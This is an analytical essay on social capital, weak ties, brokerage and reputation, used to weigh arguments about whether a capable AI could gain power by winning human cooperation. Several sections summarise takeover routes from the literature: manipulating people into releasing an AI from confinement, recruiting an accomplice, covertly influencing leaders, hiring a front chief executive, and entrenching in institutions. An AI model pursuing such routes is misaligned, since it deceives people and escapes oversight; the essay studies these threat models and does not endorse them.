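# Social capital, trust and reputation as sources of power, and whether AI can acquire them

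## The terms, and the argument that AI lacks social standing

Social capital is sociologists' term for the resources a person can call on through relationships with others, such as a loan from a cousin or a warning from a former colleague. Together with trust and reputation, it explains much of what powerful people can do. Ministers and chief executives do little of their work themselves and rely on other people to carry out their requests, pass on news and make introductions. Sociologists and economists have long studied how people gain this cooperation. More recently, the question has come up in a dispute over how fast a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) system could gain power if nobody had any particular reason to help it.

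The argument that AI lacks social standing starts from the point that an AI system could know a great deal about a group and still be an outsider to it. Suppose a government minister has a circle of a dozen or so people. A diligent outsider can learn who drafts the speeches, who fell out over the budget and which adviser the minister rings before a difficult vote, and may even end up knowing the circle better than its members do. The minister still rings the adviser, because the minister remembers ten years of sound advice and kept secrets and expects more of the same. A language model, an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text, could plausibly become the best-informed outsider there has ever been, but that knowledge would not give it the adviser's standing with the minister.

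### Power over people, and the capital behind it

Power has more than one meaning in this debate. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, follows the political scientist Robert Dahl in defining power over others as the ability to get people to do what they would not otherwise do. Power-to is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, whether or not they involve anyone else. Writers on AI often use a looser notion that covers both, in which power is anything, such as money or social connections, that helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives.

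Power over others need not involve threats. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides, with the players' consent, how the team trains and who plays where. The coach would lose most of this power if the team stopped believing in them, even if they kept the title.

The coach has, and the discredited coach lacks, something close to what sociologists call social capital, though they disagree about where to locate it. Pierre Bourdieu's *The Forms of Capital* (1986) defined it as the actual and potential resources that go with a durable network of mutual acquaintance and recognition. On this account, a person's social capital depends on how many people they can mobilise and on how much money, education and prestige those people have. Bourdieu thought it helped privileged families to stay privileged. James Coleman (1988) defined social capital by its function, as any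 aspect of social structure that helps the people within it to act. One of his examples is an obligation. If I do you a favour, I hold something like a credit slip, which I can use later if you are the sort of person who returns favours.

Nan Lin defines social capital more narrowly, as resources embedded in a social network that someone reaches and uses for a purpose. Lin separates having access to a resource from mobilising it, which allows for cases where a contact could help but doesn't. Robert Putnam, who studied regional governments in Italy and later the decline of clubs and associations in the United States, treated social capital mainly as a property of communities. For Putnam, it consists of the networks, norms of reciprocity and general trust that let people cooperate.

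The difference matters for AI. On Bourdieu's or Lin's definition, an AI's social capital depends on whether it has contacts who would act on its behalf. On Putnam's, an AI with no contacts could still benefit from operating in a place where people answer strangers' emails and ship goods before the payment clears. The argument that AI lacks social standing concerns the individual version of social capital, but the communal version is a reason to be careful with that argument.

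### Trust, reputation and standing

Trust is the willingness to depend on someone who could harm you and whose conduct you cannot fully check. People need less trust when the possible harm is limited, as when a lender holds the borrower's house as security, or when checking is easy, as when an employer can inspect every piece of work.

Trust also differs from reliance, and with AI either can easily exist without the other. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes employees who must follow a system's recommendations although they distrust it, and others who trust its advice but do not accept that it has any right to direct them. Heavy use of an AI system is therefore weak evidence that anyone would do it a favour.

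Reputation is what others believe about someone from reports or records of past conduct. It lets people trust a party they have never dealt with directly. A track record is the history behind a reputation, tied to one identity and in a form that others can inspect. Standing is the combination of trust, reputation and recognised position that leads others to listen to someone, lend to them, hire them or obey them. The minister's adviser has standing with the minister, and probably with many people who have only heard that the minister listens to the adviser.

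### Describing a relationship and having one

Social capital is non-textual because it consists of relationships, which a text can only describe. A relationship consists of what other people believe about a particular party, what they owe it and what they expect of it. If a thief copied the adviser's diary, including private phone numbers and a note of every favour since 2015, nobody would owe the thief anything, and the minister would still be in the adviser's debt.

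People have built friendships and business partnerships entirely by letter, and an AI that writes good letters might do the same, but it could not build these relationships by reading other people's letters.

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models respond to explicit instructions about authority without developing the deeper social reasoning that people bring to a hierarchy. Better models may well overcome this gap in knowledge, but even a model that understood hierarchies perfectly would have no rank until people gave it one.

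It is also unclear how someone could be indebted to an AI. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) observes that in a caring relationship between people, each responds to the other's needs, whereas AI systems have no needs grounded in their own welfare. An AI can do someone many favours, but it is less obvious what that person could do for the AI, and a favour that nobody can return seems more like a service. The paper does allow that an AI may have instrumental needs, such as electricity or data, so a debt to an AI is conceivable.

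### The argument in premises

Several sceptics about rapid AI takeover have defended parts of the following argument. Put together, it runs:

1. Much power depends on the willing cooperation of other people.
2. That cooperation follows standing.
3. Standing takes time and a personal history.
4. An AI has neither, and has no adequate substitute for them.
5. So intelligence alone gains power slowly.

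The conclusion applies only to power that depends on cooperation, which under premise 1 is much of power but not all of it. It also implies only that progress would be slow, not that it would stop.

The argument depends mostly on the words "no adequate substitute" in premise 4. People without a personal history often acquire standing in other ways. A new ambassador gets meetings in the first week because of the country he or she represents. This is inherited trust, which a newcomer receives because of the organisation behind him or her. A stranger can get a hearing through vouching, in which a mutual friend lends his or her own reputation by making the introduction. Some people also gain standing by lying about their past. Anyone who defends premise 4 has to explain why none of these routes would serve an AI well enough.

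### Grace on intelligence and its rivals

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, gave one of the fullest versions of this line of thought in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). It lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably take control of the future from humanity ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). One gap is the assumption that greater intelligence eventually beats every other advantage. Grace writes that intelligence helps in gaining power, but so do money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and not facing discrimination, and that AI systems may be short of all of these.

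The list rests on a view about where human power comes from. Grace compares Alice, a genius of the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because he has access to what a very large society has accumulated. How much of it he can use depends on his place in that society, such as whether he has a job, a vote, an audience or the presidency. An AI that has read everything Bob's society ever wrote down would have the information, but people would have to grant it a place in that society, and they might not. If its wages go to its owners, it also cannot save money.

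Grace adds some rough evidence. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only slightly cleverer than their voters. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

I doubt that these comparisons can carry much weight alone.

Everyone in them is human and grew up with a name, a family and a past, so they indicate what a little extra intelligence adds among people who already have some standing. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a much larger gap. Grace anticipates this objection and answers that the human range is already wide. In chess, about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale separate the best players from the worst, while the gap between random play and amateur play may be from 400 to 2,800 points.

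Grace also concedes a point that counts against the argument. In the world she sketches, AI systems hold no property, cannot vote, and face suspicion nearly everywhere. But they are very persuasive and nobody can stop them from talking, so there is a constant risk that people will willingly hand them power, moved by claims that they are an oppressed minority. She suggests that this is mainly prevented by everybody knowing the systems' aims. The safeguard therefore works only while the systems' reputation stays bad and widely known.

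### Lee on the official who wants a meeting

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the point about cooperation more concrete in a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Understanding AI. Lee grants a hostile AI a trillion dollars and the virtual labour of a million workers, and asks how it would build an army. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The AI would also need human workers, some of whom would guess what they were making and report it. The example is a good one because Lee assumes the AI already has the money and brainpower, which leaves only the need to get a series of people to agree.

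The obvious reply is that the AI could hire somebody to be the chief executive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, goes further and notes that the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. That seems right, and it means the AI would not need a body. But it may still need a track record, since a chief executive who works remotely has usually won the board's confidence beforehand.

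Lee's second objection is about persuasion. In another exchange on Understanding AI, he wrote that people are easiest to persuade when they are talking to someone they trust and feel connected to, and that face-to-face conversation works better than a telephone call, which works better than text. "An AI starts off with no friends", he wrote. He also expected that if a stranger began asking a company's staff oddly specific questions, the company would soon notice and tell its staff to stop answering.

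### Bostrom on social skill as a source of power

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his very different view of persuasion. Bostrom lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control. An AI with this ability could persuade people to release it from confinement, recruit human supporters, and steer states and organisations towards the actions it preferred. An AI that began without social skill might still acquire it, because a system good enough at AI research could build the missing abilities itself.

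Bostrom claims that a sufficiently skilled AI would make friends quickly enough to matter, even if it started with none. This contradicts premise 3, or at least the part about time. Bostrom also thought that one compliant accomplice would probably be enough to get an AI through the secret stage of its plan. If so, the AI would need far less cooperation than premise 1 suggests. It would need only one person to open the parcels, whereas Lee's factory needs a town council, a workforce and a supply chain.

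As the guide explains, Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A system with that much social skill would unsurprisingly gain influence, but it is unclear whether more intelligence would produce that skill. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the guide quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence facing humanity to a human facing a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the better comparison were an elephant and a mouse.

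### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Both sides have since restated their positions, with some changes of emphasis. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power is what matters and that intelligence is a distraction. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability has to turn into power and think people can intervene between the two. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, which bears directly on Bostrom's claim. They think existing tests of persuasion do not settle this because the stakes are so low. In one, subjects could lose at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

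The economist Glen Weyl says in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence already exists in corporations, democracies and religions, all of which can do things that no human can do alone. On this view, a digital system cut off from people is both less useful and more dangerous. That fits well with premise 1, though Weyl is arguing about how engineers should design AI, not forecasting whether it will take over.

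On the other side, Bengio and colleagues write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI that still depended on human labour could increase its power by covertly influencing leaders and public opinion, by paying people or companies to carry out tasks, or by hacking. Only the first looks much like winning trust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats the general argument that more power would help an AI achieve almost any goal, and adds that systems that do not prioritize gaining power will probably lose influence to systems that do. This argument covers why an AI might want social standing, but not how it would get any.

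*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes how an AI system can gain a lasting institutional role, a route that neither Grace nor Bostrom dwells on. Once the system occupies a central place in a government office, a company's workflow or a financial market, removing it becomes very disruptive. Staff may go along with it without trusting it. If that is common, people sometimes cooperate with a system only because of its position, and premise 2 needs a narrower reading of "standing" than the usual one.

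### The evidence that bears on each premise

Premise 1 depends partly on whether an AI has alternatives to human trust. Theft, hacking and automation all provide resources without anyone's goodwill, and if they provide enough, an AI may not need that trust at all.

The evidence for premise 2 comes from work in sociology and political history on how news and jobs pass between acquaintances, how people with many contacts in common keep one another honest, and how patrons hand out posts in return for loyalty. The premise would be doubtful if well-connected people did no better than equally able people without connections.

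Economists' models of how long a reputation takes to build and experiments on how soon people trust a partner they have just met both bear on premise 3. So does the ease with which people attribute character to machines. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, people readily infer warmth, competence and authority from a name, a voice or an avatar, none of which takes years to produce. Such inferences may lead people to listen to an AI, but it is unclear whether they would persist if the AI asked for money.

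Premise 4 draws on the most varied evidence, because many things could substitute for a personal history. Some are legitimate, such as a record that an AI agent builds up under one name, the backing of a well-known company, or collateral that makes trust unnecessary. Others are fraudulent. Impostors have entered wealthy and powerful circles with invented pasts, which counts against the view that standing requires a real history. But those impostors were human and could meet people in person.

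## How acquaintances and go-betweens gain information and influence

People get a surprising amount of help from others they barely know. Sociologists have studied this most closely in job hunting, because they can easily ask people how they heard about a job. Often the news came from a weak tie, an acquaintance with whom they spend little time and share few contacts. Mark Granovetter's standard explanation depends more on who knows whom than on how people feel about each other.

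### Why bridges are usually weak ties

In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, Granovetter (1973) described the strength of a tie as a combination of the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of their relationship, how much they confide in each other, and the favours they exchange.

If Anna is close to both Ben and Carla, they probably know each other. If she spends 60% of her time with Ben and 40% with Carla, and the times she sees each are independent, all three will be together 24% of the time. Close friends also tend to be alike, so Ben and Carla will probably get on. If they didn't, Anna would feel somewhat torn between them. These effects are all weaker if Anna hardly knows them.

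Granovetter then considered an extreme version of this point, in which two close friends of the same person always have some tie to each other. A tie is a bridge if it is the only path between two people. If Anna is close friends with both Ben and Carla, then Ben and Carla also have a tie, so news can travel from Anna to Ben through Carla, and the tie between Anna and Ben is not a bridge. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has another close friend, which is rare. Apart from that case, all bridges are weak ties, although many weak ties are not bridges. In a large network there is nearly always some other path between two people, so Granovetter extended the argument to "local bridges", ties between people who could otherwise reach each other only by a long path.

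New information tends to arrive over bridges, the ties between otherwise separate groups, because close friends have mostly heard the same things already. If someone tells a rumour to all their close friends, and those friends do the same, many people will hear it two or three times and the rumour may never spread beyond a few cliques.

Granovetter had some evidence that acquaintances connect people more widely than close friends do. Rapoport and Horvath had asked 851 pupils at a Michigan junior high school to list their eight best friends in order. Chains of first and second choices, traced outwards from a few pupils, reached the fewest people, while chains of seventh and eighth choices reached the most. In another experiment, white volunteers tried to get a booklet to a Black stranger through a chain of personal contacts. When the white person who first passed it to a Black contact called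 that contact an acquaintance, 50% of the chains reached the stranger, compared with 26% when they called the contact a friend.

Granovetter thought bridges might also explain why some communities organise better than others. The Italian residents of Boston's West End had close families and lifelong friends, but they failed to organise against the redevelopment that destroyed their neighbourhood. Charlestown, another working-class area of the city, fought off a similar plan. Charlestown had many clubs and local workplaces where people from different circles could meet, and the West End had few. Granovetter admitted this was speculation, since nobody had mapped either network.

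### The evidence from job changers

Granovetter interviewed professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Among the 54 who found their job through a contact, 16.7% saw that contact at least twice a week, 55.6% less than twice a week but more than once a year, and 27.8% once a year or less. Granovetter concluded that a contact's access to different information mattered more than their motivation to help, which was presumably stronger among close friends.

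The sample is small, and the middle category is wide enough to include both a friend seen every Saturday and a cousin seen twice a year. Granovetter reported an objection from a colleague, Donald Light, that most of a person's ties are weak, so most job news would come through weak ties even if they had no special advantage. Granovetter replied that nobody knew how many acquaintances people had, and that close friends' greater motivation to help should make up for their smaller numbers.

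Granovetter (1983), a follow-up also titled *The Strength of Weak Ties*, reviewed several later studies, which gave mixed results. In a branch of the Quebec government, managers had found their jobs in much the same way as the Boston sample, but professionals had used strong ties more than weak ones (51.0% against 30.8%). In Philadelphia, using a weak tie was associated with lower income among poorly educated people and higher income among the well educated. In upstate New York, weak ties were associated with better jobs only if they led to someone well placed. For first jobs, 76.2% of the weak ties used led to someone in a high-status occupation, compared with 28.9% of the strong ties. Granovetter's explanation was that poorer people's acquaintances are often just friends of their friends, so these ties don't connect them to other social circles.

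### The LinkedIn experiments

People choose their own contacts, which weakens all of these studies. Someone looking for work may add contacts because of the search, and an energetic person may have both more acquaintances and better jobs. Large studies of Facebook users found that strong ties were more useful than weak ones, the opposite of what Granovetter's theory predicts.

Between 2015 and 2019, the professional networking site LinkedIn randomly gave members different versions of the algorithm behind "People You May Know", a feature that suggests new connections. The versions differed in how many weak ties they led members to form. In 2022, researchers from LinkedIn, Harvard, Stanford and MIT published an analysis covering more than 20 million people over five years, during which members formed 2 billion new ties and started 600,000 new jobs.

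The researchers measured the strength of a tie in two ways: by how many messages two people exchanged, and by how much their contacts overlapped. They calculated overlap as the number of contacts the two shared, divided by the total number of other people either was connected to. They counted a tie as having led to a job if one person joined a company at least a year after the other reported working there, and at least a year after the two had connected. This measure is indirect, since nobody observed a tip being passed on.

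A new tie was more likely to lead to a job as the number of mutual contacts rose from zero to about ten, and less likely as it rose further. When the researchers measured the strength of ties by messages instead, the weakest ties helped most and the strongest least, with little difference in between. When they ignored the random assignment and looked only for correlations, strong ties seemed to help more, as they had on Facebook. So the apparent advantage of strong ties probably came from differences between people who form strong ties and people who form weak ones.

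In industries that use a lot of software or allow remote work, new weak ties produced more job applications than strong ones, while strong ties produced more in industries that use less software and fewer robots. These results cover only applications, because the 2019 experiments were too recent to track who got the jobs.

Granovetter's theory does not predict the inverted U. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) offers an explanation based on complex contagion, in which people act on something only after several contacts have reinforced it. In simulations on real social networks, ties of medium strength contributed most to this kind of spread. Two people with such a tie have enough mutual contacts for reinforcement, but the tie still reaches a new part of the network. Mutual contacts can also give two people a reason to trust each other, which may partly explain the inverted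 U.

### Brokers and structural holes

The sociologist Ronald Burt shifted attention from the tie to the gap it crosses. A structural hole is a gap between two groups that have no direct link, and a broker is someone who connects them. Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, starts from the observation that people within a group tend to think and behave alike. A broker therefore hears more varied information, and hears it earlier.

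The simplest way to use this position, according to Burt, is to tell each group what the other wants and what difficulties it faces. A broker can also carry a good practice from one group to another, notice that a problem in one resembles a problem in the other, or combine ideas from both. Burt calls this kind of creativity "an import-export business", since an idea that is ordinary in one department may be valuable in the next. The position can also bring political influence. Burt cites Robert Caro's account of how Lyndon Johnson built a power base in Washington in the 1930s by connecting journalists with prominent people in government.

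To measure how far someone is from being a broker, Burt uses an index called network constraint. For a person i, it is:

C(i) = sum over each contact j of [ p(i,j) + sum over each other contact q of p(i,q) × p(q,j) ]²

p(i,j) is the share of i's network time and energy that goes to contact j. The second part adds the share that goes to j indirectly, through contacts who also know j. A high score means i has few contacts or that they are mostly connected to one another.

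In a simplified version of Burt's example, two managers, Robert and James, each have three contacts and divide their time equally among them. Robert's contacts come from different groups and do not know one another, so the second part of the formula is zero. Each contact adds (1/3)² = 1/9 to Robert's constraint, for a total of 3/9, or 0.33.

James's three contacts all know one another, and each of them also divides their time equally among three people. James gives a third of his time to his first contact directly, and another 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 through each of the other two. That comes to 5/9, and its square is 25/81. Three contacts make 75/81, so James's constraint is 0.93. (Burt's published scores run up to 100 and include an adjustment for small networks.)

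### Burt's study of managers

Burt applied the index to 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company in 2001. Marginal Revolution's *Network Holes and Creativity* (2004) identifies the company as Raytheon. The managers named the colleagues with whom they discussed their work, and 455 of them each suggested one way to improve the supply chain. Two senior executives then rated the ideas from one to five without knowing whose they were. One executive left some ideas unrated as "too local in nature, incomprehensible, vague, or too whiny".

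Managers with open networks had better ideas. Ideas from the third of managers with the least constraint (the most open networks) had an average rating of 2.4, and both judges dismissed 14% of them. Ideas from the third with the most constraint averaged 1.5, and both judges dismissed 43%. Burt's model also gives a manager with a constraint score of 10 a 68% chance of a promotion or an above-average pay rise, compared with 28% for a manager with a score of 100. After allowing for rank, age, education and location, each extra point of constraint was associated with about $220 less salary for senior managers and about $690 less for directors and vice presidents, but with almost no difference for the most junior managers.

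Perhaps able people become brokers and would have done well anyway. Burt could partly check this because the company had graded 114 of the managers on a leadership course. Those with open networks had earned better grades, but once Burt took a manager's network into account, the grade did not help to predict the rating of the manager's idea. Neither did education or age. This is mildly reassuring, but a course grade is a crude measure of ability, and nobody assigned these managers to their networks at random. Burt's correlations deserve some caution, because random assignment on LinkedIn reversed the result that the correlations there had suggested.

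The index also has a problem. Johnson and Sasson (2026) argue in *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* that constraint mostly measures how many contacts people have and how evenly they divide their time among them. It barely reflects whether the contacts know one another, which is what the theory is about. Under the formula, if James had eleven contacts who all knew one another, his constraint would fall to 0.33, the same as Robert's, even though he still wouldn't connect anyone who wasn't already connected.

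In *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning*, Johnson and Sasson simulated 84,080 networks and found that the number and balance of contacts accounted for most of the variation in constraint. They also reran two published studies, one on American industries and one on investment banks, in which constraint correlated at 0.94 and 0.99 with a simpler index that ignores links between contacts. They take no position on whether Burt's theory is true.

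Their criticism may well apply to the electronics company, where directors and vice presidents had 12.6 contacts on average and the most junior managers had 3.4. Burt tested whether being named by many colleagues explained the salary results and found that it added little once his model included rank and constraint. But constraint is so closely related to the number of colleagues who named a manager that their effects are hard to separate. The safest reading is that managers who talked to more people, and perhaps to more varied people, had better ideas and better careers.

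### What a newcomer can get quickly

A newcomer can acquire weak ties fairly fast, because acquaintances take very little time. Granovetter thought it unlikely that anyone could sustain more than a few dozen strong ties, which take much more. Time is even less of a limit for an AI system that can hold thousands of conversations at once. If several groups used the same system, it could become a go-between and receive news from each group before the others did. The claim that standing takes time and a personal history therefore seems weakest where the benefit is information.

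But many of the useful acquaintances in Granovetter's study were old college friends, former colleagues or former employers, some of whom the job changers had almost forgotten. These ties were weak, but they came with a shared past that a newcomer would lack. The LinkedIn ties were new, but the researchers counted only jobs that began at least a year after two people connected, so the results don't show whether such ties help people find jobs sooner than that.

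Acquaintances are also less likely than close friends to take risks for someone. Mentioning a vacancy carries almost no risk, but recommending a candidate puts the recommender's reputation at stake. Most of Granovetter's job changers had heard about the job from the employer or through a single go-between. A few heard through a longer chain, and their contacts were much less likely to have used influence on their behalf. Granovetter compared their position to that of someone who reads about a job in the newspaper. Granovetter's 1983 paper adds that close friends are more motivated to help and usually easier to reach.

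Managers at Burt's company also got little done with good information. Ten months after the study, Burt showed the new head of supply-chain operations a list of 100 of the most promising ideas. The head knew of only 16 managers who had tried to win support for theirs. Most managers on the list had only discussed their idea with close colleagues. An AI in Timothy B. Lee's example of the secret arms factory may be in a similar position. It could learn from a wide circle of acquaintances which official decides on the permit and what that official worries about, but it would still need somebody willing to vouch for the factory.

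## How shared contacts create trust and punish its abuse

People are more willing to vouch for or do business with someone when they share acquaintances. Each side can ask about the other before a deal and complain about the other afterwards. Anyone who cheats risks their relationships with the shared acquaintances as well as with the victim. Since both sides know this, they can trust each other with larger sums than strangers could.

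James Coleman called this pattern closure, the degree to which a person's contacts also know one another. Suppose Anna trades with Ben and Carla. If Ben and Carla have never met, Anna can cheat Ben on Monday and Carla on Tuesday, and neither can do much except stop dealing with her. If they are friends, Ben can warn Carla before Tuesday, and both can stop trading with Anna. Coleman's best-known example was the wholesale diamond market in New York, where one merchant would hand another a bag of stones to examine in private, with no insurance. The merchants mostly lived in the same part of Brooklyn, attended the same synagogues and married into one another's families, so a thief would have lost his family, religious and community ties.

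Burt's brokers have the opposite kind of network, and their contacts cannot compare notes about them.

### Embeddedness and its dangers

After studying job hunting, Granovetter turned to trust, and in 1985 he argued that most trust in business comes from particular relationships and the networks around them. He called this embeddedness, which Granovetter (2005) later defined as the extent to which economic action depends on things that are not economic in content, goals or processes. Economists in 1985 tended to explain honest trade either by contracts and company rules that deter cheating or by a general morality that people have absorbed. Granovetter thought both explanations left out whom people deal with. A general morality may explain why a traveller tips in a roadside restaurant far from home, but perhaps not why anyone hands over a year's stock on credit.

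Granovetter also ranked the information people use to decide whom to trust. Hearing that someone is generally reliable is better than nothing. A report from a trusted friend who has dealt with the person is better, and information from one's own past dealings is best, because it is easy to get, detailed and known to be accurate. A partner who expects more business also has a reason to keep behaving well, and may become a friend after some years. Granovetter cited a study of house builders in Massachusetts, who rarely used more than two or three subcontractors in each trade, however many projects they had or other firms were available.

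He did not think close relationships always make people honest. An employee can embezzle only if the employer trusts them with the accounts, and a large fraud needs a team whose members trust one another. His example, also from the diamond trade, was a company owner who in 1982 was sending a finance firm invoices for sales that had never happened, with help from his accounting staff. When one of the staff began to cooperate with investigators, the owner hired someone to kill her and her assistant. The killer also shot three television technicians who came to help.

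### The Maghribi traders

The most famous historical case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from North Africa who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Their letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat (Old Cairo) kept old papers that might contain the name of God. A merchant in Fustat could avoid a long voyage by asking a trader in Palermo to sell his goods, but the trader could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

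The economic historian Avner Greif argued that these agents stayed honest because they feared that cheating one merchant would lose them work from the others too. In *The Maghribi traders* (2012), he calls this a multilateral reputation mechanism, unlike a bilateral one, where only the victim responds.

A simplified version of Greif's model gives the condition under which honesty pays. Suppose an agent earns s more each year from one merchant than he could earn elsewhere, and the arrangement has a probability d of surviving from each year to the next. From next year onwards, it is worth s × d/(1 − d) to him. If he works for n such merchants, and a share q of the others will drop him for cheating one, he does better by staying honest as long as the gain from cheating is less than:

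s × d/(1 − d) × [1 + q(n − 1)]

With s at 10 dinars and d at 0.8, an agent with a single merchant has 40 dinars of future income to lose, so the merchant would be unwise to trust him with 100. An agent with ten merchants who all act together has 400 to lose. If he cheats one and only half of the other nine hear about it and act on it, he has 220 to lose.

In Greif's model, merchants who have lost nothing still avoid a useful agent who cheated someone else, but only if they expect other merchants to avoid him too. All agents are equally tempted to cheat, so cheating does not reveal a bad character, and nobody punishes a merchant who hires a known cheat. But if everyone expects the other merchants to avoid the cheat, he has little future income to protect and is more likely to cheat again, so each merchant prefers to hire someone else. If people instead expect only the victim's close associates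 to react, the cheat has as much to lose as any other agent, and the other merchants may as well hire him.

Greif found several letters that fit this account. Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, faced a rumour that he had embezzled another Maghribi's money, and complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters. He eventually cleared his name but still struggled to find partners. Khalluf ben Musa, in Palermo, sold an associate's pepper cheaply and later got a better price for his own. He shared the extra profit with the associate, although he had no legal duty to and was planning to do less business with him.

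### The dispute over the courts

Edwards and Ogilvie rejected Greif's account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008). They pointed out that the traders could use Jewish courts and Muslim judges, and that the Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Many informal arrangements ran alongside formal partnerships, which specified each side's investment and share of the profits. Collective punishment also needs far more information than a boycott by the victim alone, because the news has to reach the whole group quickly and accurately. In their view, none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition of traders had existed.

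Some of the argument is about translation. Edwards and Ogilvie thought someone had accused Abun in court, but Greif replied that the word in the letter, *majlis*, could mean any gathering place. They also disagreed about Yahya ben Musa, a Tunisian agent whose debtors withheld payment during a dispute over the proceeds of a sale. Edwards and Ogilvie attributed the hostility to a separate legal claim. Greif answered that it was part of the same dispute, and that the accuser had already appealed to the court several times without success. The accuser then threatened to tell Jewish communities everywhere what Yahya had done.

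Greif also counted the disputes between merchants and agents in the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cited, and found only four in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. In his 2008 rebuttal, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, he found that legal activity of any kind took up less than 1% of the documents' content. About 15% of the letters' content concerns other traders' behaviour. Edwards and Ogilvie later objected that the surviving papers are too unrepresentative to show how much the courts mattered. The objection is reasonable, since merchants had more reason to write to each other about prices and people than about lawsuits.

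The two sides have moved closer than their tone suggests. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, a page on his website, Greif says that in 2008 his critics called the legal system the main way of enforcing contracts, but by 2012 they thought the evidence too thin to rank it against reputation. Edwards and Ogilvie accept in the abstract of their published article that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped with enforcement. Greif says he never denied that the traders used courts, which registered agreements, settled accounts and made misconduct public.

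Other specialists are also divided. The historian Jessica Goldberg, in *Making Reputation Work* (2011), thought the business community helped enforce agreements as a group, though not in the way Greif proposed. The next year, she called threats to reputation "a very minor plank" on top of markets and law. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (2019), read about 200 of the letters and reached a view closer to Greif's. Traders in each port knew one another well, and a few merchants with very large businesses connected the ports, so news could travel far in a few steps. This could have deterred cheating without a formal coalition or the power to expel members.

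Bernstein reports a finding by Goldberg that supports this view. In places beyond the postal routes, more than half of the trading transactions in the letters led to a complaint about an agent or a report of loss. We would expect this if letters kept agents honest, though remote places may have been riskier for other reasons. The traders' most common arrangement, the *suhba*, was an exchange of services in which neither side could sue the other for idleness or poor work, so much of the enforcement must have come from reputation or the hope of further business. The evidence that the whole community ever boycotted anyone is much weaker.

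### Trust among Chinese entrepreneurs

*More or less guanxi* (Burt, Bian and Opper, 2018) analyses trust using a survey of 700 Chinese entrepreneurs, who described 4,664 contacts. *Chinese Entrepreneurs, Social Networks, and Guanxi* (Burt and Burzynska, 2017) describes the survey, which was carried out in 2012 in Shanghai and two neighbouring provinces. The entrepreneurs named the people who had helped them most when they founded the business and at up to five later turning points, their most valued current contacts, and the person who had given them most trouble that year. They also said how close these people were to one another.

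Entrepreneurs tended to trust a contact more when that contact had stronger connections to their other contacts. Burt and colleagues attribute about 60% of the variation in trust to this kind of network context. About 10% was associated with differences between the entrepreneurs in characteristics such as well-being, politics, business and background.

These shares describe why trust was higher in some relationships than in others, so the 60% is not the portion of trust in any one friendship that comes from mutual friends. Nor do the shares show that closure caused the trust, since people who already trust two friends often introduce them to each other. The entrepreneurs reported both the trust and the links between their contacts, and they may have overestimated how well two people they liked got on. The 10% covers differences between the people doing the trusting, so it does not suggest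 that a contact's honesty hardly matters.

In some strong ties, however, trust is high whether or not the two people share contacts. Burt and colleagues call them *guanxi*, a Chinese word for personal connections. These ties tend to be old and to date from an important event, such as a crisis in which the contact helped. They stand out most among entrepreneurs with small, closed networks or small, marginal families.

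One of Burt and Burzynska's examples shows that shared contacts may not be enough to create trust. An entrepreneur with 105 employees had four main contacts who all had ties to one another. He highly trusted only the two who were relatives, whom he had known for over 20 years and had sought help from at several turning points. He trusted another contact less, even though he had known that person for eight years and they met every week.

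### How gossip exaggerates

Shared contacts can pass on an inaccurate picture of someone. In the 1990s, Ronald Burt and Marc Knez studied managers at a large American technology company. They found that managers who had many contacts in common with a colleague were more likely to trust that colleague if the two were close, and more likely to distrust them if they were distant. They argued that people tend to tell stories that fit what the listener already seems to think. Someone who mentions a doubt about a colleague therefore hears other people's doubts in return, and mistakes them for independent evidence.

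The Maghribi traders knew that gossip could exaggerate a debt. In a letter that Bernstein quotes, Abun complained that one person would say he owed a hundred gold coins, another five hundred, and that it finally became a thousand. A closed group can therefore punish an innocent person as thoroughly as a guilty one. A newcomer's first mistake may also do more damage than a similar mistake by an established member, whose friends tend to describe it more kindly.

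### What a voucher stakes

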